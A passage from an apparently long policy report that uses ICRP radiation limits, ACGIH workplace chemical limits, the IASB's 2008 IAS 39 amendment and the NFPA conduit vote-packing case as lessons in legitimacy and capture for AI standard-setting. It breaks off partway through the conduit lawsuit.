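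ICRP's record is better evidence of whether it is neutral than the complaints it gets from both directions, and that record doesn't look like capture. ICRP more than halved its worker limit in 1990. In 2007 it warned that the limit for the lens of the eye might need revision, and in 2011 it cut that limit from 150 mSv a year to 20 after new evidence on cataracts. These decisions made work harder for hospitals and nuclear operators. But the record can't rule out a milder bias, in which people who have spent their careers around radiation come to see its usual risks as normal.

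Throughput has improved most. ICRP put drafts of the 2007 recommendations out for public consultation in 2004 and 2006, and it now posts all its reports for comment. In a 2018 report on the ethical foundations of its system, it listed its underlying values as doing good and avoiding harm, prudence, justice and dignity, and committed itself to accountability, transparency and inclusiveness. ICRP is more open about its values than most technical bodies, but a commitment to prudence doesn't settle whether to tolerate a risk of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. ICRP is now revising its whole system of recommendations, with workshops in several countries, and could use the revision to separate its estimates from its proposals about tolerable risk. Its slow pace is a weakness, since the last two full sets of recommendations came seventeen years apart and the latest is nearly twenty years old.

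ICRP is strongest on output legitimacy. By the time of its 2004 draft, it could report that nearly all countries had written the 1990 limits into national law. Recorded doses have also fallen substantially, though ICRP credits this mainly to the duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable rather than to the limits. That duty has left few workplaces where the limit itself makes much difference. ICRP can also check its coefficient against decades of data on exposed people, and nothing comparable exists for AI.

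The American proposal would therefore remove the part of the system that has done most to keep doses low. The dose limits themselves would not change (Fortune, 2026), although the proposed rule would let operators apply for higher public limits case by case. Below 0.25 mSv a year, an operator would no longer have to try to reduce the public's dose. The present objective for radioactive wastewater from power plants is 0.03 mSv. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Pappas that operators had in practice driven doses as low as possible and forgotten the word "reasonable". Amir Bahadori, a nuclear engineer at Kansas State University, doubted that doses would stay low without pressure to reduce them.

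The regulator expects the change to save the industry about $9.5 million a year, while a single plant can cost more than $30 billion. The change matters more to workers, because the American limit is still 50 mSv. David Richardson, an epidemiologist at the University of California, Irvine, calculates that a career spent at that limit would add about 20 percentage points to a worker's lifetime risk of cancer. ICRP designed its limits as a backstop to the duty to reduce doses, but it cannot stop a government from keeping the limits and dropping the duty.

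## Workplace chemical limits: expert thresholds that rested on company data

The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) publishes limits for chemicals that people breathe at work. Despite its name, it is a private association with no formal tie to the US government. Its first members, in 1938, were federal, state and local health officials. Academics and industry consultants joined within a few years. A committee of volunteers has issued a list of limits almost every year since 1946. West Germany adopted the list in 1955, and Britain, Japan, Sweden and many other countries drew on it for their own.

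Like ICRP, ACGIH based its claim to authority on expertise. But ICRP could draw on decades of public research on atomic bomb survivors, while ACGIH's committee got much of its evidence from the companies that made the chemicals.

Each limit, called a threshold limit value (TLV), is a concentration in air, given in parts per million (ppm) or milligrams per cubic metre. ACGIH defines it as the concentration that nearly all workers may breathe day after day, over a working lifetime, without adverse effects. OSHA, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforces American workplace limits, repeats this definition. ACGIH puts no number on "nearly all", and an adverse effect can be anything from stinging eyes to cancer. ICRP's coefficient lets anyone work out the risk at its dose limit, but a TLV comes with no coefficient, so a worker cannot tell whether it leaves one person in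 a thousand unprotected or one in ten.

### How a value is set, and how the 1968 list became law

ACGIH's *TLV/BEI Development Process*, last revised in June 2023, describes the present procedure. The committee puts a chemical on a public list of substances under study and invites data. One or more members then review the literature, identify the effect that matters most and propose a value. Once the full committee and ACGIH's board approve the draft, ACGIH publishes it as a notice of intended change. Outsiders have three months to comment, in no more than ten pages plus supporting material, before the committee votes on adoption and the board ratifies the result. The committee does not consider whether employers can afford to meet a value or have the technology to do so. ACGIH keeps secret who wrote each draft, and it charges for its list of limits.

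The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gave OSHA a one-time power to adopt existing federal standards and national consensus standards. A volunteer committee had written ACGIH's 1968 list as guidance for professionals, but the list qualified because the government already applied it to its contractors under the Walsh-Healey Public Contracts Act. OSHA adopted nearly all of it on 29 May 1971, making those limits legally binding on employers across American industry.

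### The evidence the companies supplied

The first major audit of the committee's work came seventeen years later, in Castleman and Ziem's *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values* (1988). They went through the 1986 edition of ACGIH's *Documentation*, which gives the reasons for each value, and marked every chemical for which an unpublished company letter, report or conversation had been important. They then tried to find the originals. The New Jersey Department of Health had already asked ACGIH and seventeen companies for copies. Castleman and Ziem also searched old committee files at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal research institute where some committee members had worked.

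Castleman and Ziem found that unpublished company information had been important in setting limits for 89 chemicals and was the only basis for another 15. Together these made up more than a sixth of the list's nearly 600 entries. Castleman and Ziem could find written copies of far less than half of this information. They acknowledge that deciding what was "important" took judgement and that other reviewers would have produced a slightly different selection. The 15 limits with no other basis are less open to dispute.

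Much of this information consisted of a sentence or two about "industrial experience". For zinc stearate, a powder used in making rubber, the *Documentation* cited observations by the tyre company B.F. Goodrich that workers had inhaled the dust for many years without harm. The company later said that it had thrown the letter away and that nobody had studied the workers systematically. For an iron compound, the *Documentation* reported that none of the six rats in a DuPont test had died. It did not mention that all six had shrunken testicles, and it is unclear whether DuPont ever told the committee.

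Company employees also did some of the committee's work. Theodore Torkelson, a toxicologist at Dow Chemical, began working with it in 1970, and James Morgan of DuPont followed in 1972. ACGIH's *Threshold Limit Values for Chemical Substances in Workroom Air* (1975) lists both as consultants without naming their employers. ACGIH later said that such consultants had no official vote, but the minutes show that they had the main responsibility for drafting the case for values on their own employers' products. In a follow-up, *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, Castleman and Ziem (1994) counted more than forty Dow products assigned to Torkelson and twenty DuPont products assigned to Morgan and a colleague.

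Vinyl chloride, the raw material of PVC plastic, shows the harm this could do. In 1961 Torkelson and others published animal tests that found effects at 100 ppm, and they recommended a limit of 50. ACGIH's limit was 500. The committee proposed cutting it to 50, but in 1966 its chairman, Herbert Stokinger, met about fifty company representatives, who told him that 50 might be too low. Torkelson suggested waiting for more experience, and the committee did. The 500 ppm limit therefore stayed in the 1968 list and passed into American law. In 1974 it came out that vinyl chloride workers had died of a rare liver cancer and that animals had developed the same tumours at 50 ppm. OSHA set a limit of 1 ppm that year, and the industry met it and kept growing. ACGIH did not lower its limit to 5 ppm until 1977, when Torkelson was in charge of the substance.

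The committee's value for tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive, was 0.075 milligrams per cubic metre. It rested mainly on industry's word that one manufacturer observed that limit without apparent harm. In 1967 Robert Kehoe, the lead industry's foremost medical expert, wrote to Stokinger in confidence that he would not risk exposing a group of men to that level and that no part of the industry applied it. He wanted the committee to drop the value quietly. In January 1968 the committee announced that it was considering a lower value. On 1 April a DuPont employee reported, apparently by telephone, that workers exposed to more than the limit had nearly normal amounts of lead in their urine. Within two days the committee had decided to raise the value to 0.10.

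Companies had good reason to want high values, which kept down the cost of controls and let a manufacturer sued by a sick worker argue that exposures below the TLV had seemed safe. Hervey Elkins, a Massachusetts health official who retired from the committee in 1975, complained that industry representatives often recommended values well above the levels at which their own plants took action.

The committee still had reason to use company data. Before 1971 no federal agency regulated the air in ordinary factories, state agencies had little money, and companies held most of the knowledge about exposure and illness, much as AI companies now hold most of the evidence about their own models. Stokinger, a government scientist, spent years asking for more data and in 1969 called the chemical industry's contribution on new substances "pathetic". Even in the late 1980s the committee had only $30,000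 a year, most of it for travel. It often had to choose between basing a limit on weak evidence and setting none. But it could have insisted on written copies of the data and given the drafting to someone with no stake in the product.

### The values compared with the studies behind them

Castleman and Ziem showed that the evidence was hard to check, which left open whether the values were wrong. Roach and Rappaport (1990), in *But They Are Not Thresholds*, tested that directly, using only the published studies that ACGIH cited. They collected studies of people from the 1976 *Documentation* and kept those that reported both the exposure and the number of people with the effect the value was meant to prevent. This left 158 groups of people exposed to 70 substances. They then searched the 1986 edition only for exposures at or below the value.

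| Finding | 1976 edition | 1986 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals with a value | 488 | 600 |
| Substances with usable human data | 70 | 29 |
| Share of people at or below the value who had the ill effect | 17% | 14% |
| Variation in values that the exposures in the cited studies account for | 26% | 61% |

The limits were meant to protect "nearly all workers" but had protected about five in six. The 1976 figures were worse for chemicals that irritate the eyes, nose or throat, with 93 of 174 people affected at or below the limit. Roach and Rappaport also reread the original papers on 28 substances and found that people had suffered ill effects at exposures below the limit for 21 of them. ACGIH set its limit for chlorine dioxide, a bleaching agent, at 0.1 ppm, partly to prevent bronchitis, but the study it cited had found slight bronchitis in seven of twelve workers exposed to less than that.

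The values did, however, track the exposures already present in the factories studied, and the typical value was within a factor of two of the average exposure. Roach and Rappaport concluded that the committee had largely recorded what industry could already achieve and presented it as a threshold for harm.

Their percentages need some caution. Most of the groups were small, with a median of about ten people. The totals count sore throats alongside lung disease and do not subtract people who would have had the same symptoms without exposure. Companies also have reason to keep more poisonous chemicals at lower concentrations, which could be an innocent explanation for part of the match between values and exposures. None of this explains why so many of the cited papers contradicted the values they were supposed to support.

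Secrecy had helped hide the problem. ACGIH had no files of its own on the old company material and refused Castleman and Ziem access to the committee's minutes. They could reconstruct the committee's work largely because government employees who had served on it left their papers at NIOSH. But the sources Roach and Rappaport checked had always been in libraries. Their audit suggests that publishing references does little good unless someone has the job of checking them and the power to demand a correction. OSHA was the obvious candidate for that job, but it had adopted the list as a block.

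### ACGIH's defence and its reforms

Stokinger replied that in more than forty years nobody had suffered serious health effects where exposures stayed at or below the TLVs. Roach and Rappaport asked why, in that case, ACGIH had cut its value for benzene from 100 ppm to 10 ppm and for vinyl chloride from 500 ppm to 5 ppm. Ernest Mastromatteo, the committee's chairman in 1988, said that the values were health-based and might not protect some unusually sensitive workers, a description that is hard to apply to one worker in six.

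Stokinger had given a more candid defence in 1968, writing that values taken from industrial experience were "realistic" and avoided large safety margins that would lead to "wasteful over-engineering". Weighing cost against health is legitimate, and American law requires OSHA to consider feasibility. But people who read a TLV as a health threshold did not know that the committee had already made that trade-off. Norway's authorities, by contrast, treated the review of the evidence as scientific and the choice of the limit as political. Castleman and Ziem wanted exposed workers' representatives to have a substantial part in that choice. ACGIH's committee had made only occasional, token attempts to recruit a union hygienist.

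ACGIH's best defence is that it never asked for its values to become law. In March 1988 its board objected to outsiders treating them like regulatory standards, and OSHA's *Permissible Exposure Limits* reprints the board's statement. A guideline that a trained hygienist interprets at the workplace does not need to be as precise as a legal limit.

The first reforms did little. By the early 1990s ACGIH had removed the citations to unpublished company material from its *Documentation*, but the limits based on that suspect evidence remained. Castleman and Ziem found that for 85% of the chemicals whose entries the committee revised in 1991, it had not re-examined the limit itself in the previous five years.

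ACGIH's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2000), revised in 2007, goes further by requiring committee members and consultants to disclose jobs, consulting work, grants and investments that a limit value could affect. They may have to withdraw from a decision or resign, and ACGIH dismisses anyone who hides a relevant conflict. The committee also now accepts unpublished studies only if the owner lets ACGIH release them on request. This last rule directly addresses what went wrong before 1988. The conflict rules are harder for outsiders to judge, because ACGIH keeps the disclosure forms confidential and the committee deliberates in private.

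### The opposite attack

As later revisions made most values stricter, the main complaints began to come from industry. In December 2000 three groups of companies sued ACGIH over its values for vinyl chloride, ceramic fibres and trona, a mineral used to make glass and baking soda. The trona companies argued that the committee lacked openness, independent review and proper safeguards against conflicts of interest. Castleman and Ziem had made similar criticisms on behalf of workers.

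ACGIH settled all three suits by March 2002. In the trona case, according to ISHN's *Exposure limit lawsuit settled out of court* (2001), it withdrew the proposed value and stated that there was no evidence of health effects beyond possible passing irritation. It also admitted that a senior committee member had wrongly led the companies to believe that the committee would wait for their study. The suits strained the finances of this small volunteer body. ISHN's *AIHA to give ACGIH 100000 for TLV improvements* reports that a sister association, the American Industrial Hygiene Association, gave it $100,000 for its defence and for improving its process, more than three times the committee's annual budget in the 1980s.

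In a second wave of litigation, solvent makers, the National Mining Association and others sued ACGIH in 2004 over its values for silica, copper, diesel particles and the solvent n-propyl bromide. They argued that ACGIH was in effect making federal rules without following the procedures that federal law requires. According to Karmel's *The Threshold Limit Values Controversy* (2008), the court dismissed the federal claims against ACGIH in March 2005 because statutes on public rule-making and advisory committees do not bind a private organisation. It also held that the First Amendment protects ACGIH's right to publish its opinions. EHS Today's *Judge Rules in Favor of ACGIH in TLV Lawsuit* (2008) reports that the last claim, under a Georgia law on deceptive trade practices, failed in May 2008.

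The companies' objection had merit, although they raised it only when the values began to cost them money. Since 1983 OSHA has required chemical suppliers to put ACGIH's current value on their safety data sheets, so a committee vote can change what a supplier must tell its customers. The National Association of Manufacturers challenged this requirement in 2006 and lost because it had missed a sixty-day deadline by about two decades. The 2005 ruling meant only that ACGIH, as a private body, did not have to follow the procedure required of public bodies, and no court in these cases ruled that ACGIH's own procedure was fair.

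### Limits that the law froze

OSHA's exposure limits have the reverse problem. They refer to a fixed list, so they stayed the same while ACGIH kept revising its values after 1968. In 1989 OSHA tried to update them with a single rule covering 376 substances, taking about 350 of the limits from ACGIH's 1987 list. NIOSH thought 98 of the values protected workers too little. Industry groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, challenged the rule in court. In 1992 an appeals court struck it down because OSHA had not shown for each substance that the risk was significant and the new limit feasible, as the Act requires. The 1971 limits came back into force.

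The law let OSHA adopt hundreds of weakly supported values at once, then required a full case for correcting each one. OSHA says it has issued complete new standards with exposure limits for only sixteen substances since 1970. EPA (2023) counts eighteen and compares that with more than 1,200 limits on the German list. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, since the American figure excludes the limits OSHA inherited.

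American workers still rely mostly on the inherited limits. OSHA's list covers fewer than 500 chemicals, and when the agency asked for ideas on updating its limits in 2014, 95% of them had not changed since 1971, according to ISHN's *OSHA chemical exposure standards dangerously out of date*. OSHA has replaced very few since. Most of the inherited limits come from ACGIH's 1968 list, and the rest come from other consensus standards of the period.

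A frozen limit can be stricter than its successor. ACGIH raised its value for tetraethyl lead after 1968, so Castleman and Ziem warned that updating the legal limit to match would weaken it. For many other chemicals, OSHA calls its old limits outdated and inadequate. It recommends that employers consider stricter limits from California, NIOSH or ACGIH, but it can enforce only its own.

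## International accounting standards: a private rule-maker under political pressure

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), a private body in London, writes the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), the rules that companies in much of the world follow when they publish their accounts. About 160 countries use them, according to *Political Ideology Shapes Reporting Regulation* (Becker, 2025). American law copied ACGIH's list of chemical limits once and then left it mostly unchanged, but countries that use IFRS usually adopt new standards as the IASB issues them. Their governments therefore have a continuing interest in what it decides. In October 2008 European governments pressed the IASB to change a rule on bank losses, and it did so within a week, without public consultation.

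An accounting standard determines when a bank must report a loss. It isn't a risk line, because it doesn't limit the risks the bank may take. But regulators calculate a bank's capital partly from its accounts, so a change in the standard can make a weak bank look sound even if its assets stay the same.

### How the IASB makes a standard

The IASB belongs to the IFRS Foundation, a non-profit organisation with three tiers (IFRS Foundation, 2023). The IASB and a newer board for sustainability reporting write the standards. Above them, 22 Trustees appoint the boards' members, raise money and oversee procedure, but take no part in technical decisions. The Trustees answer to a Monitoring Board of public authorities that regulate capital markets. The Monitoring Board did not exist in October 2008.

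The foundation cannot levy taxes, so it relies heavily on voluntary contributions from governments and companies, including the large accounting firms. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chair Threatens Global Companies’ Accounting Flexibility* reports fears that these funders could influence the standards. The foundation's American counterpart, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), receives fees from listed companies under federal law. Countries' shares of the seats on the foundation's bodies have not simply matched their contributions. In 2012, according to the Journal of Accountancy, Americans held 20% to 25% of the seats, while the United States paid less than 10% of the contributions from countries.

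For a major new topic, the IASB usually begins with a discussion paper that describes the problem and possible solutions. It then publishes an exposure draft, the full text of the proposed standard, and normally allows 120 days for comments. The board discusses the replies in public meetings, revises the draft and votes. It publishes the final standard with its reasons and the views of any members who dissented. It reviews major standards after companies have used them for a few years.

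Comments sometimes change the result. When bankers and officials wanted a quick replacement for the rule at issue in 2008, an IASB representative refused to promise a date. Moody and Canham explain in *IFRS users could have a new financial instruments classification* that comments had led the board to rethink earlier drafts and even reissue some.

A finished standard is binding only once a government, a stock exchange or a lender requires it. The European Union made IFRS compulsory for the group accounts of most listed companies from 2005, but it decides on each new standard separately. The European Financial Reporting Advisory Group (EFRAG), a private body, gives technical advice, a committee of member states votes, and the European Commission turns the approved text into EU law. The EU can also leave out part of a standard, which accountants call a carve-out, as it did in 2004. The United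 States has accepted IFRS accounts from foreign companies since 2007 but does not let American companies use IFRS instead of US standards.

A single French or German company cannot refuse an IASB standard it dislikes, but the European Union can. Because the Union is one of the most important users of IASB standards, its threat to stop using them influences the board far more than a company's comment letter does.

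### October 2008

The rule in dispute was International Accounting Standard 39 (IAS 39), on financial instruments. It required banks to report assets held for trading at fair value, roughly their market price that day, and to count any fall as a loss. Banks could report ordinary loans at cost, less an allowance for borrowers who were unlikely to pay. If a bond held for trading was worth €90 on 1 July 2008 and €70 on 30 September, the bank had to report a loss of €20, even if the borrower had made every payment. IAS 39 did not let the bank reclassify the bond so that it could be reported at cost like a loan, whereas American rules allowed such moves in rare cases.

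Supporters of fair value thought investors should see the €20 loss. Many bankers thought that panic had made market prices meaningless, and that reporting them would spread the panic.

On 7 October, European finance ministers asked that EU companies have the same accounting options as their competitors starting in the third quarter, according to a Commission statement that Mondo Visione (2008) reprinted. The Accountant reported that the IASB was under pressure to act because the EU might otherwise do so alone, possibly with another carve-out. The ministers had a better claim to input legitimacy than the IASB's experts because most of the ministers belonged to elected governments. But they spoke for one region and took up a complaint from its banks. Other countries that used the same standard had no comparable say.

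The IASB then got the Trustees' agreement to bypass its normal procedure, according to *IAS 39/IFRS 7*, a page on the accounting news site IAS Plus. On 13 October the IASB issued an amendment that let banks move some assets out of the trading category in rare circumstances. Banks that acted before November could backdate the move to 1 July, so the bank in the example could leave the €20 out of its trading losses.

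This step did the most damage to throughput legitimacy. The IASB published no draft, so investors had no chance to object. Haste also made the work less competent. According to a later European Commission regulation, the IASB had to clarify on 27 November when its amendment took effect. A comment period might well have caught the unclear date.

The European bodies moved just as quickly. EFRAG's *IAS 39 and IFRS 7 Amendments* shows that the advisory group also skipped public consultation and recommended the change on 14 October. The committee of member states approved it unanimously the next day, according to IAS Plus' *EC Declaration on IAS 39 and IFRS 7* (2008), and the Commission made it law. The vote gave the amendment the consent of 27 governments, but it did not make up for the missing consultation, because the ministers had already asked for this result.

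Whether the amendment succeeded on output depends on whose problem it was meant to solve. It worked for banks. *Widespread use of the amendment to IAS 39*, a study by the accounting firm Mazars, found that eleven of twelve European banks used the option and avoided €13.5 billion in losses. About a third of a wider group of 219 European banks used it extensively. Headline profit became less informative for investors, although banks had to disclose the market value of the assets they had moved. The amendment also removed a real difference between European and American rules, which was a reasonable aim even if the timing was suspicious.

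The IASB's chair, David Tweedie, told The Accountant that the board would not have amended IAS 39 without the crisis. The board compromised its own procedure to protect the reach of its standards. If it had refused and the Union had carved out the rule, European banks would still have got their relief, and there would have been two versions of IAS 39. According to A-Team Insight, European securities regulators supported the amendment partly because it avoided another carve-out.

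Giving way also invited further demands. IAS Plus' *EC asks IASB to amend IAS 39* (2008) lists three more changes or clarifications that the Commission requested before the end of October and wanted in time for banks' annual accounts. If Schmidt is right that bad procedure discredits even good results, the lasting damage was that investors could no longer assume the next change would go through the normal process.

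### The Monitoring Board

The Monitoring Board came into being on 1 February 2009. Its founding members included the European Commission, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Japan's Financial Services Agency. Market regulators had proposed such a body in 2007, before the October 2008 amendment strengthened the case for it. According to an accounting guide on the O'Reilly platform, critics had complained that the Trustees chose their own successors. ICRP's members are still chosen by the existing members.

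The new Monitoring Board takes part in nominating Trustees and approves their appointment. This improved accountability, because the Trustees now had to explain themselves to a forum with some power over them. It improved input legitimacy only slightly, because voters are linked to the standards only through a long chain of appointments. They choose a government, which appoints regulators, who approve Trustees, who appoint the board members who write the standards. The Monitoring Board cannot rewrite a standard, and it had no direct effect on whether the standards worked.

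It also did not free the IASB from political pressure, since the authorities best placed to apply pressure sit on it. In September 2025 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, warned that his agency might reconsider its acceptance of IFRS accounts from foreign companies if the IASB did not get full and stable funding, Thomson Reuters reports. He also wanted the foundation to put accounting ahead of sustainability standards, which he regarded as a distraction. The American threat, like the European one in 2008, was to stop accepting the IASB's work. A regulator may reasonably ask whether a body it relies on can pay its bills, but Atkins also demanded a say in which subjects the foundation should work on.

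Public supervision has at least brought the foundation's leaders closer to government. Cohn's *New chairs named for IASB, IFRS Foundation* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Trustees named Steven Maijoor as their next chair and Sam Woods as chair of the IASB. Maijoor used to head the EU's securities regulator, and Woods was a deputy governor of the Bank of England. ESG Post's *IFRS Foundation appoints Steven Maijoor and Sam Woods to top leadership roles* adds that the Monitoring Board approved Maijoor's selection.

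### Whose voice carries

European ministers bypassed the IASB in 2008 because European companies had not got what they wanted from within it. Büthe and Mattli (2011) offer an explanation for the companies' failure in *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy*, a summary of their book *The New Global Rulers*. Firms influence a private global rule-maker if they learn of its plans early and present a common position, and both depend on how well their domestic institutions fit the international body. In accounting, the United States had a single strong standard-setter, FASB, with long experience of working much as the IASB now does, while Europe had several national bodies with different traditions. In product standards, European countries have well-coordinated national bodies, while American ones compete with each other. Büthe and Mattli conclude that American interests tend to prevail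 in private financial rules and European interests in product standards.

*Assessing the IASB* (Büthe and Mattli, 2008) reports a survey of 749 senior finance executives at listed companies in the United States, Germany, France and Britain. The survey closed in February 2008, eight months before the amendment. The table shows the share who rated each aspect of the IASB's work good or very good, starting with the aspect on which the two groups differed most.

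| Aspect | United States | Europe | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 75% | 38% | 37 |
| Transparency | 80% | 51% | 29 |
| Inclusiveness | 72% | 44% | 28 |
| Due process as a whole | 88% | 65% | 23 |
| Accessibility | 69% | 52% | 17 |

Among executives who had written comment letters, 93% of Americans thought the letters were effective, compared with 51% of Europeans. For speaking at public hearings, the figures were 89% and 40%. Both groups had the same formal rights to comment and testify, but the Americans apparently found them much more useful.

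The survey supports only half of the explanation. It found that 67% of European firms usually knew about new standards by the time a draft was open for comment, compared with 56% of American firms. So any American advantage did not come from individual firms being better informed. It may have come from FASB and other organisations that spoke for them.

The American answers also deserve somewhat less weight. Only 18% of the American companies used IFRS for any of their accounts, so most of these executives were praising a process whose results did not bind them. Fewer than 90 of the Americans had ever tried to influence an IASB standard, and the 93% figure comes from only some of them. The Europeans had just been required to switch to IFRS, and 59% of them thought the costs to their company had outweighed the benefits, so some of their complaints about procedure may have been about the standards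 themselves.

Companies on neither side controlled the outcome. About 60% in both places opposed a move to full fair value accounting, and large majorities expected the IASB to make it anyway. The IASB kept moving in a direction that most of the companies it regulated disliked, whereas ACGIH's committee had let chemical companies talk it out of stricter limits. The survey did not cover investors, whom the IASB was trying to serve, or employees or taxpayers. It measures perceived legitimacy among the regulated companies, which is useful mainly for judging whether they will cooperate.

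In October 2008, Europe won a rule change by acting outside the IASB's procedure, where Europe's domestic institutions were strongest. Even then, the change copied an American rule.

### How adoption came to replace participation

National accounting bodies set up the IASB's predecessor in 1973, and *Standardization Cycles* (Botzem and Dobusch, 2012) traces how it became a small board of experts. In the early years, representatives of many national professions took part, and the standards combined their different rules. This gave the organisation fairly good input legitimacy but poor standards, since companies could choose among so many permitted methods that their accounts were hard to compare. Few governments or markets relied on the standards.

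From the late 1980s the organisation removed most of the options in its standards and wrote them increasingly for investors. In 2001 it cut its decision-making body from more than 50 people to 14 and adopted a structure much like FASB's. Most English-speaking countries had made an independent expert board a condition of enforcing the standards. The European Union then decided to make the standards compulsory, and the World Bank made some of its loans conditional on their adoption.

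Botzem and Dobusch describe this as a cycle. Wide participation first makes a standard acceptable, and acceptance helps it spread. Once enough companies and governments depend on the standard, it has output legitimacy, and the standard-setter can narrow participation without losing them. They find the same pattern in Microsoft Windows, which Microsoft first developed with IBM and then controlled alone once most computers ran it. The process can also reverse. After the financial crisis, the European Parliament and small businesses demanded more accountability from the IASB, and the Monitoring Board was part of the response.

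Two cases are little evidence for a general theory, and they differ in that Windows spread through sales and accounting standards largely through law. The theory still explains why a standard-setter might consult widely at first and less later. An AI standards body that invites everyone to its first meetings may have little reason to keep doing so once governments cite its thresholds.

Scholars disagree about whether the IASB's consultations made up for the narrower board. Richardson and Eberlein (2011), in *Legitimating Transnational Standard-Setting*, find that the IASB first based its credibility on technical competence, with due process as another important source of legitimacy. On this view, a body without voters can earn authority by giving notice, hearing objections and explaining its decisions. Botzem and Dobusch are more sceptical and regard the process mainly as consultation that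 leaves the board in control. Both views can be right, since a comment period may improve a standard and expose weak reasoning without giving outsiders a share in the decision. But if the IASB's authority does rest partly on due process, the board gave up one of the main reasons for anyone to obey it in October 2008.

In *The Legitimacy of the IASB*, Danjou and Walton (2012) defend the board by pointing to its support from the G20 governments, the European Commission and the European Parliament, and add that politics has always been part of standard-setting. Danjou was a member of the IASB at the time. Their argument is a good answer to the charge that the IASB has seized power, since governments can withdraw their support and have threatened to, but it does not show that the standards achieve their purpose.

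### Whether adoption improved the markets

IFRS are supposed to make accounts more reliable and easier to compare. Investors should then trade shares more readily, because they worry less that the other side knows something they don't. Economists call this ease of trading liquidity, and can measure it by, for example, the gap between a share's buying and selling prices at the same moment. An early study of 26 countries, *Mandatory IFRS Reporting Around the World*, found that liquidity rose on average around the time the standards became compulsory. Together with the number of countries adopting the standards, this looked like proof of good output.

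Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013), in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, asked whether the standards had caused the rise. They collected quarterly data from 2001 to 2009 for companies in 56 countries, 35 of which had adopted IFRS. They also surveyed regulators and accountants to find out when each country had substantially strengthened its enforcement of accounting rules, for instance by creating an agency to check companies' accounts without waiting for a complaint. Companies end their financial years in different months, so some published their first IFRS accounts earlier than others. This helped the researchers separate the effect of the new reporting rules from general market movements.

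| What the country changed | Change in liquidity |
|---|---|
| Standards and enforcement together (Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Britain) | Rose by 18% to 23% |
| Standards only, elsewhere in Europe | No reliable gain |
| Standards only, outside Europe | No gain |
| Enforcement, at a different time from the standards | Rose by about 16% |
| Enforcement only (Japan) | Rose by about 15% |

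Australia, which has a record of enforcement similar to Britain's, adopted IFRS without strengthening enforcement at the time and saw no significant gain. This suggests that the gains elsewhere did not come just from countries with strong legal systems applying the new standards better. Christensen and colleagues also looked at European companies that had chosen to use IFRS before they had to. The compulsory switch changed little in the standards these companies followed, yet their shares became more liquid in the five countries that had tightened enforcement, and not in the others. Japan is the most awkward case for the IASB, because liquidity rose there although Japanese companies were not required to use its standards.

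Christensen and colleagues conclude that the change of standards was probably not an important cause of the gains. They are more cautious about what did cause them, because Germany tightened its auditing rules in the same year and other reforms may have accompanied the enforcement changes elsewhere. Their judgement of which changes counted as substantial was partly subjective, and they studied only liquidity, not costs or other benefits such as cheaper capital. Barth and Israeli (2013), in *Disentangling mandatory IFRS reporting and changes in enforcement*, reply that the evidence, taken at face value, suggests that both the standards and enforcement mattered. The data cannot rule that out in the five countries where the two changes came together. But if the standards alone caused the gains, it is hard to explain why so many countries adopted them and saw none.

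Adoption is therefore the wrong measure of a standard-setter's success. It shows how far a rule reaches, and it may reflect pressure from a lender or a wish to match everyone else. ICRP's limits also spread to nearly every country, but they were not the main reason that doses fell. If ten AI companies adopted the same capability threshold, that would not show whether anyone tested their models properly or stopped a release when a model crossed it. To find out, someone would have to compare companies that had the same threshold but faced different checks, as Christensen and colleagues did with countries.

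The IASB could not have done the checks itself, because it has no power to inspect a company's books. Germany gave that job to a new panel in 2005. In each of its first two years, the panel examined about 130 listed companies and found errors in the accounts of roughly a third.

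## US building and boiler codes: what happens when interested firms control the process

European governments got what they wanted in 2008 by persuading the IASB to suspend its own procedure, but American companies have turned technical codes against a competitor without any such suspension. Two cases reached the US Supreme Court in the 1980s, one about electrical conduit and one about a safety device for boilers. The lawsuits revealed who paid, who voted and who drafted which letter, details that outsiders seldom learn about a standards committee.

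### Packing the meeting

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private body, publishes the National Electrical Code, a set of rules for wiring buildings. In the 1980s the NFPA had more than 31,500 members from industry, labour, insurance, medicine, the fire services and government. Many states and cities copy the code into law with little change. Testing laboratories normally won't certify a product the code doesn't allow, and many insurers won't cover a building that violates it, so a product can lose much of its market before any legislature acts.

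Conduit is the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls and floors. The code allowed steel conduit, and nearly all the conduit sold was steel. In 1980 a company called Indian Head began to offer PVC plastic conduit, which it said was cheaper to install, easier to bend and less likely to cause short circuits. The fear that PVC would give off toxic fumes if a high-rise building caught fire also had some scientific basis. One of the association's expert panels approved the plastic for the 1981 code. The proposal then went to the annual meeting, where a simple majority of the members present could adopt or reject it.

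According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic conduit. Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, recruited 155 of them, including employees who had nothing to do with electrical products and a sales director's wife. The companies paid more than $100,000 for membership, registration and attendance, or about $435 a vote. Group leaders with walkie-talkies told the recruits where to sit and when to vote. Few of the recruits had the documents needed to follow the discussion, and none spoke. The members voted against plastic conduit by 394 to 390. If all the recruits voted as instructed, the other members favoured it by 390 to 164.

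Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which refused to change the result. The board accepted that the steel companies had circumvented the rules but found that they had not broken any.

Indian Head then sued Allied under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. The jury found that Allied had broken no association rule and had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe, but that it had still subverted the process and unreasonably restrained trade. The jury awarded Indian Head $3.8 million for lost profits, a sum the law triples.

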